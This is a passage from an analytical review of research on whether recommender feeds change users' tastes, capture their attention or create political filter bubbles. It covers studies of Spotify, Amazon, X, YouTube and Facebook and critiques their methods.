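Personalization brought more people to podcasts, narrowed what each of them played, and made them less like one another. Fleder and colleagues found the opposite, partly because their comparison group had no recommender, whereas Spotify's comparison users saw popular podcasts, often the same ones as their peers. People with personal lists were always likely to look varied next to people who all chose from similar lists.

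Users with the personalized shelf also played 10 percent more podcasts from other parts of the app, such as search and their own library, and the podcasts they played there were slightly less varied. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations can affect preferences. Another possible explanation is that users who enjoyed an episode went to their library for the next one, because the shelf disappeared once they had played or followed any podcast.

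The researchers kept tracking both groups after the experiment ended, which is unusual in this field. Over the next eleven weeks, the differences between the groups shrank quickly and in some cases vanished. If two weeks of personalized suggestions had given people a lasting taste for certain kinds of podcast, some of the gap should have remained. The test is limited because the number of podcasts on users' homepages varied a good deal in the following months, and because two weeks is short compared with the documentary viewer's year of clips. The researchers say that longer exposure might have a different effect.

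Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) studied far more people in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, but mostly without an experiment. Their main data cover over 100 million listeners in July 2019. They object to using entropy to measure diversity because it ignores how similar the items are. A person who divides her time between two Beatles songs gets the same score as one who divides it between funk and Gregorian chant.

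Their alternative represents each song as a direction in a 40-dimensional space, where songs that often appear on the same playlists point in similar directions. They average the directions of the songs a listener plays, weighted by number of plays, and measure how closely those songs align with the average. A listener who plays near-identical songs scores close to 1. One who splits her plays equally between two songs at right angles to each other scores 0.71, and a listener with a wider spread scores lower.

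The vast majority of listeners heard a narrower range of music through Spotify's algorithms and curated playlists than when they chose for themselves. People whose listening broadened over a year also tended to move away from this programmed music. Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open, since recommendations may narrow what people listen to, or people may turn on a radio station when they want more of the same and use search when they want to explore.

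Breadth is also a poor measure of taste, because a person's score can stay the same while what they like changes completely. The scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between one July and the next, but if the pop listener had given up pop and played only jazz, her score might not have changed.

The more recent *Follow the Guides* (2021), which the streaming service Deezer posted, concludes that the effect of recommendations on variety depends on the kind of user, and that playlists made by editors and by algorithms may have opposite effects. In *Reframing the filter bubble through diverse scale effects in online music consumption*, Shakespeare, Chareyron and Roth (2025) describe a recent shift towards comparative methods. The choice of comparison can reverse the result, as it did in the simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues.

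### How hard it is to leave a category

These studies all examine what people consume. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Jonathan Rystrøm (2023) examined how hard it is for them to change, which bears more directly on Russell's claim that recommenders make people predictable. Rystrøm analysed Amazon book reviews from 1998 to 2018 using Barrier-to-Exit, a measure Rakova and Chowdhury proposed in 2019.

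The measure works on one reader and one category at a time. For each period, it multiplies the reader's star rating of each book by how well the book fits the category, then adds up the results. This total is her revealed preference for the category. Her normal range is the average of her recent totals, plus or minus two standard deviations. She counts as having changed her preference when her total goes from above this range to below it, and her Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the totals in between. A thriller reader who passes through totals of 4, 5 and 3 on her way down has a barrier of 12, while one who passes through a single total of 4 has a barrier of 4.

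After adjusting for how active people were and for differences between readers and categories, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by about 1.8 percent a year, which compounds to 43 percent over twenty years.

The sample makes this hard to interpret. The data contain about 15 million users, of whom roughly 350,000 had written more than 20 reviews. Only 50,626 of those, or about one user in 300 overall, had also changed a preference in the way the measure requires. They are unusually keen reviewers, but the more serious problem is that all of them eventually left their old preference. A reader whom recommendations kept on thrillers for twenty years never drops below her range, so she has no barrier and isn't in the analysis. If Amazon had kept more readers from ever changing, the sample would have excluded them, and the average barrier could even have fallen. Readers who lost interest overnight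 are missing too, because they have no intermediate totals to add up.

There are few observations from Amazon's early years, so a small number of readers may strongly affect the slope. Public reviews are also only a small part of what Amazon's recommender learns from, which is probably mostly purchases and browsing. The study also has no baseline of readers without recommendations. A higher barrier means that people took longer to leave a category, or wrote more favourable reviews before leaving it. Longer book series or a change in reviewing habits could have that effect.

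Rystrøm says he has no "smoking gun". He also cites a 2014 study of MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues that should make critics of recommenders hesitate. It found that users saw a slightly narrower range of films over time, but the narrowing was smaller among those who followed the site's recommendations, so some people's range evidently narrows without much help from a recommender.

### Whether the data are about welfare at all

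In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) question whether recommenders have any genuine information about the preferences that matter to a person's welfare, a doubt that a larger sample would not remove. Researchers usually justify recommenders by saying that the systems estimate people's preferences and find items that satisfy them, which is supposed to leave people better off. That justification needs an account of which preferences matter to a person's welfare and how her choices reveal them. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of this kind and relies on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since discredited.

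Even if a flawless study showed that the documentary viewer's liking for clips was real, lasting and unaffected by displayed scores, it would still be unclear whether satisfying that liking is good for him. Holtz and colleagues say explicitly that they studied podcasts from the company's point of view and did not ask whether listeners were better off.

The doubt is stronger for some data than for others. MovieLens users rate films after watching them, on a site where they have every reason to be honest, so their ratings are surely better evidence of what they enjoy than a tap on a clip, though still only evidence of enjoyment. The fourfold distinction remains useful despite the doubt. We need a theory of welfare to claim that the service did the pop listener good, but not to establish that she learned to appreciate jazz and did not merely hear of it.

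### What would show a lasting change

None of these studies establishes that a recommender gave people a lasting new taste. The MovieLens experiment found changes in beliefs and viewing, and the television experiments found changes in ratings. The iTunes and Spotify studies found changes in consumption, but in the one case where researchers kept measuring after the recommendations stopped, most of the change disappeared. Rystrøm's readers did change, but his data can't isolate Amazon's role. The absence of a demonstrated lasting change is only weak evidence that such changes are rare, since hardly anyone has looked for them over a long enough period.

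A better study would randomly assign new users to a personalized feed or a plainer one for a year, then put both groups on the same feed for several months. Users can take months to adapt to a different feed, so researchers who followed up for only a few weeks could mistake habit for taste. Even after several months, researchers shouldn't rely on what people choose to play, because a year of use leaves behind saved albums, subscriptions and a better knowledge of what is available. They should instead give both groups the same unfamiliar items and ask how much people enjoyed them, because each explanation predicts a different result on that test.

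| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The user learned that the items exist | Describe the same items to the comparison group | The gap in listening closes |
| The user learned to appreciate them | Test the skill directly, for example by asking people to tell two bassists apart | Skill has risen along with liking |
| The rating followed a displayed score | Ask again weeks later with no score in sight | The gap in ratings closes |
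| The user came to like a different kind of thing | Play both groups unfamiliar items after months on the same feed | The gap in liking remains, with no difference in skill or information |

Researchers won't always be able to tell appreciation from a different kind of liking, because a test can miss a skill that the listener has. For the documentary viewer, they would also need to include long films among the unfamiliar items. If he enjoys these films as much as the comparison group does when someone shows him one, he has kept his old taste and lost only the habit of choosing them.

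Behaviour away from the platform is also useful, because the recommender doesn't choose the options there. The pop listener's concert tickets are better evidence than her thirty albums, because she had to find them herself.

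## Checking whether captured attention matches what users want

The documentary viewer might still enjoy a long film when a friend puts one on, yet spend every evening on clips. In that case the app hasn't changed his taste, but he may have wanted to spend those evenings differently.

Showing that a feed captured someone's attention takes different evidence from showing that it changed their taste. To show a change in taste, an investigator compares the user's taste with what it would have been under another feed. To show captured attention, the investigator compares how the user spends their time with how they want to spend it. A feed can do either without the other. For example, the music service changed what the pop listener likes, but she may listen for as long as she means to.

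### Two selves with one history

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move it out of reach. The host means well, and the platform in the paper's model also wants only to make its users happy. It goes wrong because it judges what people want by what they do, so removing the profit motive would not solve the problem.

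In their model, the user has two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. The reflective self can end the session only after an item that doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. It also decides whether to open the app, knowing roughly how such visits tend to go. The platform sees a single history of items watched and can't tell which self was responsible for each.

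Four numbers describe the user's situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is what the same time would be worth to the user away from the app.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self keeps the session going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of those costs the user W. Adding the two phases gives:

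Items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 1.6, W = 1 and q = 0.8 when the documentary viewer opens his app. He wants about five clips, which are worth 5 × 0.6 = 3 to him. The company then makes its clips more moreish without making them better.

| Moreishness (p) | Clips watched | Value to him |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
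| 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would mean nine clips and a loss of 1, so he stops opening the app. The company would see his use climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this pattern to explain why people who announce that they are deleting an account are often its heaviest users. They also prove that when a company can vary only moreishness, the level that maximizes use leaves the user with no benefit.

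If the company had instead found clips that kept his reflective self interested for longer, with q = 0.875 and p = 0, he would also have watched eight clips. The session would have been the same length, but the clips would have been worth 4.8 to him, compared with zero in the table.

Moreish content isn't always bad for the user, because people often enjoy what grips them. Suppose each clip's value rises by 0.8 × p as the clips become more moreish. The user's benefit then rises from 3 at p = 0 to 4 at p = 0.5, and falls back to 3 at p = 0.75. A company that removed everything gripping would make the user worse off.

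The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. This is a substantial assumption, because those preferences can be snobbish or moralizing, a problem the endorsement test shares. The model also leaves out any lasting effect of what people watch, so it doesn't realistically describe a year on an app. But it does show that how much people use an app can diverge from how much they benefit, even when their tastes stay fixed.

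### What it takes to retrain a feed

A user who dislikes her recommendations could try to correct them by choosing more carefully. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes how much patience that requires. In the paper's model, her reflective self decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and her impulsive self determines how long she engages. The algorithm learns from those decisions and recommends whatever it predicts will hold her attention longest.

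One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose accepting one of the singer's songs leads to ten songs on autoplay, and accepting a calm one leads to four. If she accepts everything, the service has no reason to play calm music. To make calm music the better choice for the service, she has to turn down the singer's songs more than six times in ten. Each time, she gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later.

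Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how far ahead she looks. Shirali defines the burden of alignment as the shortest horizon over which a user must plan to steer the algorithm, and shows that each type of user has a threshold. Users who plan beyond it can align the algorithm with their interests, while those who don't end up serving the algorithm's objective. Other people's behaviour matters too, because the service has to work out what kind of user she is, which is harder if many similar-looking listeners really do want the singer.

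The language learner would have to refuse sitcoms after work, when she is least inclined to think about next month's recommendations. Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort can reduce the threshold considerably. An extra click on a button that does nothing else for her would be enough, since it lets her show strong disinterest without giving up the session.

These are theoretical results about an algorithm that responds optimally to its users. They don't show how many evenings the language learner would need on a real service, or whether the extra click would affect its recommendations at all.

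### Auditing X against what its users say

Two audits of X have compared its ranking with something other than engagement. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023, when the platform was still called Twitter. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said of each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

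Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much answers typically vary.) The political tweets it chose were also angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and people felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's selection.

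In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. By users' own account, the extra time came with very little extra value, and with less value where politics was concerned. This is roughly what the two-selves model predicts, but it doesn't support the broader claim that people dislike ranked feeds.

The participants were online survey workers and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influences the chronological baseline, because people often follow accounts it has shown them. Ranking by stated preference, if proposed as a remedy, can also have drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by people's answers, the new feed contained less anger but also fewer tweets from the other political side.

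The second audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), studied 715 American users in September and October 2024. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts the participants followed. The researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

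They compared these results with each person's own ranking of the values, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The posts available from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.30. For the values that the algorithm promoted, the correlation was −0.15, so the algorithm tended slightly to promote values that people said they cared about less. Participants thought the algorithm was better aligned with their values than it was.

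| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A replication found a similar gap between the parties, but with a slightly positive figure for Republicans, 0.04.

The last row suggests an explanation. People like and repost things they agree with, but they reply to things that annoy them. Because X's formula weights replies much more heavily than likes, a Democrat who argues with posts she dislikes may be shown more of them, and argue with those too.

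The evidence for this explanation is thin, and Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test. Their data on individual engagement consist of 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8 percent of engagement, which would be about 65 replies if that share applies to these events. What someone values can also differ from what she wants to read. A person who cares about kindness may want to see reports of cruelty, and may be acting on her values when she replies to them. Milli and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about individual tweets.

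The results may also not describe X's current feed, because the data were nearly two years old when the study appeared and the company has changed its ranking weights since 2023. Checking this would require a new audit of the same kind.

Two smaller pieces of evidence are consistent with these audits. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people choose which values their feeds should promote, and found that the resulting rankings were uncorrelated with those of their engagement-based feeds. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults readily distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first. But their answers partly reflected concerns about what other people should see, so an "ideal feed" in a survey may be closer to a view about good citizenship than to what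 people want to read themselves.

The negative correlation on X gives some support to Brown's claim that feeds systematically fail to match users' second-order desires, but the correlation is weak and barely appears among Republicans.

### Paying people to put the phone down

The experiment with phone limits that Brown cites was designed to measure how much of their app use people would rather avoid, which surveys about posts can't do. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They defined addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using an app today increases the demand for it tomorrow, and a self-control problem, in which people use it more than they would have chosen in advance.

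To measure habit, they offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. If each evening's use were a fresh decision, as it is in the two-selves model, the difference should have disappeared when the payments stopped.

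The researchers used the limits to measure self-control. Brown reports that most people who could set binding limits did so and kept them. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to have the feature for three weeks. People without limits or payments also repeatedly underestimated their future use, by about 6 minutes a day, even when the researchers had just reminded them of their recent totals.

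People predicted habit formation fairly well but hardly acted on it. Those who knew the payments were coming could have made things easier for themselves by cutting down beforehand, but they cut down by only 12 percent as much as the researchers' model predicts for someone who takes habit fully into account. Similarly, the documentary viewer could know that watching clips tonight will make tomorrow's harder to resist, and still watch them.

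Allcott and colleagues estimate that without self-control problems, people would use these apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31 percent. That is more than twice the 22 minutes that the limits saved, because in their model, lower use today also weakens tomorrow's habit. The larger figure therefore depends on the model's assumptions, including how fast habits fade. The participants were volunteers, the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, which an ordinary settings menu doesn't do. A policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) repeats the figure of about one-third, but it uses the same 2020 experiment and so doesn't confirm it independently.

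Even if the estimate is correct, it leaves about two-thirds of use unexplained by self-control problems. It is also an average, so it doesn't show whether a particular person regrets an evening on her phone. A habit that persists after three weeks of payments could reflect routine, liking, or both, because the experiment measured minutes of use, not enjoyment.

### Short video and attention spans

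The documentary viewer may instead complain that he can no longer sit through a film. People often say that short video shortens attention spans. This claim is about what he can do, and it could be true even if he still likes documentaries and doesn't want to spend less time on his phone.

Giving up on a film after twenty minutes is poor evidence that a viewer has lost the ability to concentrate. He may concentrate perfectly well until he remembers that his phone offers something quicker. If he sits happily through a film in a cinema with his phone switched off, his attention span is probably fine.

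A correlation wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose a survey finds that people who watch two hours of clips a day do worse on a concentration test. The clips may have weakened their concentration, but people who already find it hard to concentrate may also prefer clips, and poor sleep could lead to both. A meta-analysis of many such surveys gives a more precise estimate of the correlation without showing which explanation is right. Following the same people for several years helps, because researchers can see whether heavy viewing comes before the decline. Even then, something else, such as depression or a new job, may have caused both.

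Allcott and colleagues' experiment avoids most of these doubts because it assigned people at random. The group that received payments reported better concentration and less distraction, but showed no statistically significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. These results are self-reported, and they can't be attributed to short videos because the payments covered all use of six kinds of app, from Facebook to web browsers. People may also concentrate better because their phones interrupt them less, without any change in how long they can pay attention.

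This evidence suggests that using a phone less can help people feel more focused, but it is too indirect to show whether clips damage attention. A direct test would assign some people to watch clips and others to watch longer videos for the same number of minutes a day, over several months. Equal viewing time would let researchers separate the effect of short videos from that of more screen time. They would then test both groups on a long task with no phone in the room, and again some weeks after they stopped watching, to see whether any difference lasted.

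### Why heavy users prefer the algorithm

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm to chronological feeds* reports a survey from the summer of 2026 in which 46 percent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 percent preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38 percent preferred chronological feeds and 44 percent preferred algorithmic ones. If feeds often hold people longer than they want, one might have expected the heaviest users to like them least.

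Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it. Their preference for algorithmic feeds may be an acquired taste, but a single survey can't establish this because it doesn't show what they preferred before they became frequent users.

Heavy users may have liked algorithmic feeds from the start and used social media more for that reason. If people who prefer the algorithm are only about twice as likely to be heavy users as people who prefer chronological order, the survey would produce these percentages even if nobody had changed their mind. Sky TG24 also reports that the preference for chronological order is strongly linked to age, so age could explain some of the gap if heavy users are mostly of the ages that care less about it.

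Habit is another possible explanation, since people may prefer the feed they are used to and find any other awkward. There is also a practical one, which is that someone who follows 2,000 accounts has more to gain from having posts sorted than someone who follows forty. Milli and colleagues found that people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall. A user who follows many accounts may sensibly prefer the algorithm as a tool and still want to use it less, as the people who set binding limits in the phone experiment evidently did.

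Moving a random group of heavy users to a chronological feed would help separate these explanations. The trial would have to last long enough for them to adapt, and everyone would then choose which feed to keep. If most of the users who were moved kept the chronological feed, their earlier preference for the algorithmic one probably came from habit. If most switched back, habit would be a less likely explanation, but they could have acquired the taste or had it all along. Researchers would need to have asked new users to choose too, before they spent much time on either feed, to tell which.

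## Reading the evidence on filter bubbles

Researchers have switched large random groups of people between algorithmic and chronological feeds, mostly to study their politics rather than which feed they came to enjoy. Much of this work tests an idea the American activist Eli Pariser popularized in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). Pariser feared that personalized search results and feeds would surround people with what they already agreed with, and they wouldn't notice what was missing.

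The filter bubble idea combines three claims: that personalization narrows what people see, that the algorithm is more responsible for this than people's own choices, and that this narrowing changes what people think. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. A man who follows only left-wing accounts may see only left-wing posts, but he chose those accounts himself, and if he has held the same views for twenty years, the posts may not have changed his mind.

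In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish a filter bubble from a "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become more extreme over time. People inside a filter bubble may see the same mild opinions for years. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci described rabbit holes in a 2018 newspaper essay about YouTube, where videos about jogging led her to videos about ultramarathons, and videos of Donald Trump's rallies led her to white supremacist rants.

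### How narrow feeds are

Like-minded sources supply a significant share of what people see on Facebook. Liu and colleagues' review of the research attributes some of this, but not most of it, to personalization. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with one of the researchers, adds that some conservative Facebook users live in a bubble, though the algorithm may not be the cause.

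*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best figures for X. Several hundred American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in the algorithmic feed and the first 100 in the chronological one. Among Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4 percent of political posts in the chronological feed and 9.3 percent in the algorithmic feed. Among Republicans and independents, the figures were 52.4 and 54.2 percent.

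The Democrats' narrowest feed was therefore the one they had built by choosing whom to follow, and the algorithm showed them slightly more content from the other side. This fits Epstein and colleagues' finding that X promoted posts at odds with its users' values. However, the algorithm promoted political activists from users' own side more strongly than activists from the other.

X's algorithm also leaned conservative for everyone. Conservative posts were about 20 percent more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while liberal posts were about 3 percent more likely. Audits of other platforms also report political leans. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023) describes a test with 360 automated accounts, and *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports a Republican lean that engagement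 figures did not explain. A feed that leans the same way for everyone may well influence its users, but it isn't a filter bubble, because the lean doesn't depend on what each person already believes.

These measurements go out of date quickly. After Epstein and colleagues published their results in August 2026, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied that they no longer held. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he said that the prediction of replies had been the largest source of infuriating posts, and that X had changed its use of that prediction the previous month.

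### The algorithm or the viewer

If someone watches a lot of far-right videos on YouTube, the recommender may have led the viewer to them, or the viewer may have gone looking for them. Records of what people watch can't settle this because they don't show what YouTube recommended. Researchers can use automated accounts to record recommendations, but these accounts don't show what a real person would have watched without the recommendations.

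*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined the two methods. The researchers took 125 viewing histories from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. Of these histories, 32 were centrist and 93 came from a group that watched mostly far-right news. That group accounted for only about 1 percent of all the histories, so a random sample would have included hardly any of its members.

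For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations instead. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the first 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage. The researchers scored each video by its channel's politics and calculated:

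Preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the recommendation-following bot watched

A positive number means that a person with right-wing tastes chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied. The gap was small for centrists. For the others, it grew by about 0.003 for each far-right video among the first 60 when the comparison was the top sidebar video. Thirty more such videos would widen the gap by about 0.09, slightly more than one standard deviation of the partisanship scores. A heavy viewer of far-right videos would therefore have seen less partisan videos by accepting YouTube's suggestions. A further test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

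The researchers also examined how long YouTube keeps recommending videos based on an old interest. They had bots watch far-right videos and then switch to videos from a centrist's viewing history. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage to the end of the 90-video test. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar. Thirty videos might take one evening for someone who watches clips and several weeks for someone who watches documentaries.

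This is strong evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommender was steering its most partisan viewers toward more partisan videos in 2023. It doesn't apply to earlier versions, because YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and claimed that this cut the watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 percent. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also had no data from phones, and they compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

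What they call "preference" may also partly reflect YouTube's earlier influence. The people whose histories they used had been watching YouTube before the records began, and YouTube had presumably recommended many of the videos in those histories. If the recommender had given a man a taste for far-right videos in 2018, the formula would count that taste as his own. The study shows that recommendations were milder than such a man's habits, but not how he acquired them.

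Other research supports a large role for viewers' choices but doesn't settle what led to those choices. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which viewers of extremist YouTube channels tended to be subscribers already, but note that a recommendation may have introduced them to those channels. Media Bias Detector's *Examining media coverage of misinformation* reports that 0.4 percent of algorithmic recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. That share is too small to support the claim that YouTube radicalizes its typical viewer, but a platform that makes billions of recommendations could still introduce many people to such channels.

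### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on a set of experiments. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the chronological-feed experiment described earlier. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. A third experiment reduced reshared posts.

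All three changed what people saw, but none detectably changed their political attitudes. The chronological feed ran for three months. In the commentary *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, Garcia (2023) concluded that the results show the limits of trying to depolarize people by changing news-feed algorithms.

A dispute followed over the comparison feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made a series of temporary emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not accounted for these changes, so for part of the experiment, people on the algorithmic feed did not have Facebook's usual algorithm.

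This matters most for the finding that people saw more untrustworthy content on the chronological feed. Suppose such content normally makes up 3 percent of the algorithmic feed and 2.5 percent of the chronological feed, and the emergency changes cut the algorithmic figure to 2 percent. A study during the emergency would find more untrustworthy content on the chronological feed than on the algorithmic one, and a study in an ordinary month would find the reverse. Both measurements would be accurate, but the first would mislead a reader who took it as a description of Facebook's usual algorithm.

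The dispute bears less directly on the findings about political attitudes. If Meta made the algorithmic feed calmer than usual, the two groups' feeds may have been more alike than at other times, making a difference in attitudes harder to detect. But the changes were temporary, and the feeds still differed enough to substantially affect how people used the platforms. The dispute is a good reason to doubt that these results describe Facebook's algorithm in general, but it doesn't suggest that the study missed an effect on attitudes.

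### A bubble built for an experiment

Liu and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave people more slanted recommendations than YouTube would have. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about a single policy issue. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four studies, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage.

In the first three studies, participants answered questions about the issue and returned a week later to watch videos. After an opening video, the site offered four recommendations at a time, and participants could choose up to four more videos this way. For half the participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. The other participants received two from each side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants answered the questions again immediately afterwards.

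The slanted recommendations affected what people watched. Liberals who received them chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with balanced recommendations, and conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 points less often than conservatives with balanced ones. Some moderates also spent several minutes more or less on the site, depending on which side the opening video took.

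The researchers measured opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and their studies were large enough to reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04. In most comparisons they found none. The two exceptions were in the third study, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 in the conservative direction and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 in the same direction. That study had the most usable participants, so its results may reflect a small effect that the other studies missed. But the second study covered the same issue and found no such effect, so the results may also be due to chance.

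The fourth study tested the rabbit hole idea. Participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The series that became more extreme changed opinions no more than the steady one, although the side the videos took did affect moderates' opinions. The researchers also analyzed transcripts of real YouTube recommendations and found that extreme videos tended to lead to slightly milder ones, the opposite of what Tufekci had described.

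Liu and colleagues defend the length of their sessions by noting that the typical persuasion experiment in the same journal exposed people to its material for 101 seconds, and that some much shorter videos have changed entrenched political views. That is a fair reply to the claim that 23 minutes could never change an opinion. But the two groups did not watch very different things. Each person made at most four choices, so a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points comes to between a quarter and a half of one video per person. A large effect from such a small difference would have been surprising.

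The experiment therefore rules out the strong claim that a slightly more partisan set of suggestions quickly changes most people's minds. Liu and colleagues say it can't rule out effects that build up over months or years, or effects on a small, susceptible group. Unlike YouTube's, their recommendations also didn't adapt to each person's viewing history.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation. They could do this because X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". The polling company YouGov recruited active American users, asked which feed they already used, and paid them to use a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, about 85 percent of whom said they had kept to their assigned feed always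 or most of the time.

This gave the researchers two experiments. Before the study, 76 percent of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 percent used the chronological one. Within each group, the researchers compared people who switched to the other feed with people who kept the one they had.

The table gives the main results. The last two columns are differences in percentage points, which the researchers calculated before rounding.

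| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
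| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Followed political activists | 12.0% | 14.4% | +2.3 | −0.7 |

The Republican priorities were issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Every effect of switching on is statistically significant at the 5 percent level except the effect on following activists, which narrowly misses it. None of the effects of switching off is significant. A small sample is unlikely to be the reason, because 3,759 people took part in the switching-off comparison and 1,206 in the switching-on comparison.

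When the researchers combined all the questions about policies and current events into one index, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had switched would be more conservative than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 53 percent of the time. The effect is noticeable for seven weeks with a different feed setting, but much too small to count as political conversion.

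Neither switch changed people's party identification or their affective polarization (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other). Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes are too rigid to change in a few weeks, although they note that another team did change affective polarization by re-ranking posts on X according to their hostility. The effects on opinion seem to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

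### Why switching off might do nothing

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, including many by conservative activists, and some users start to follow those accounts. If they later return to the chronological feed, they still see the activists' posts, because that feed shows posts from everyone they follow.

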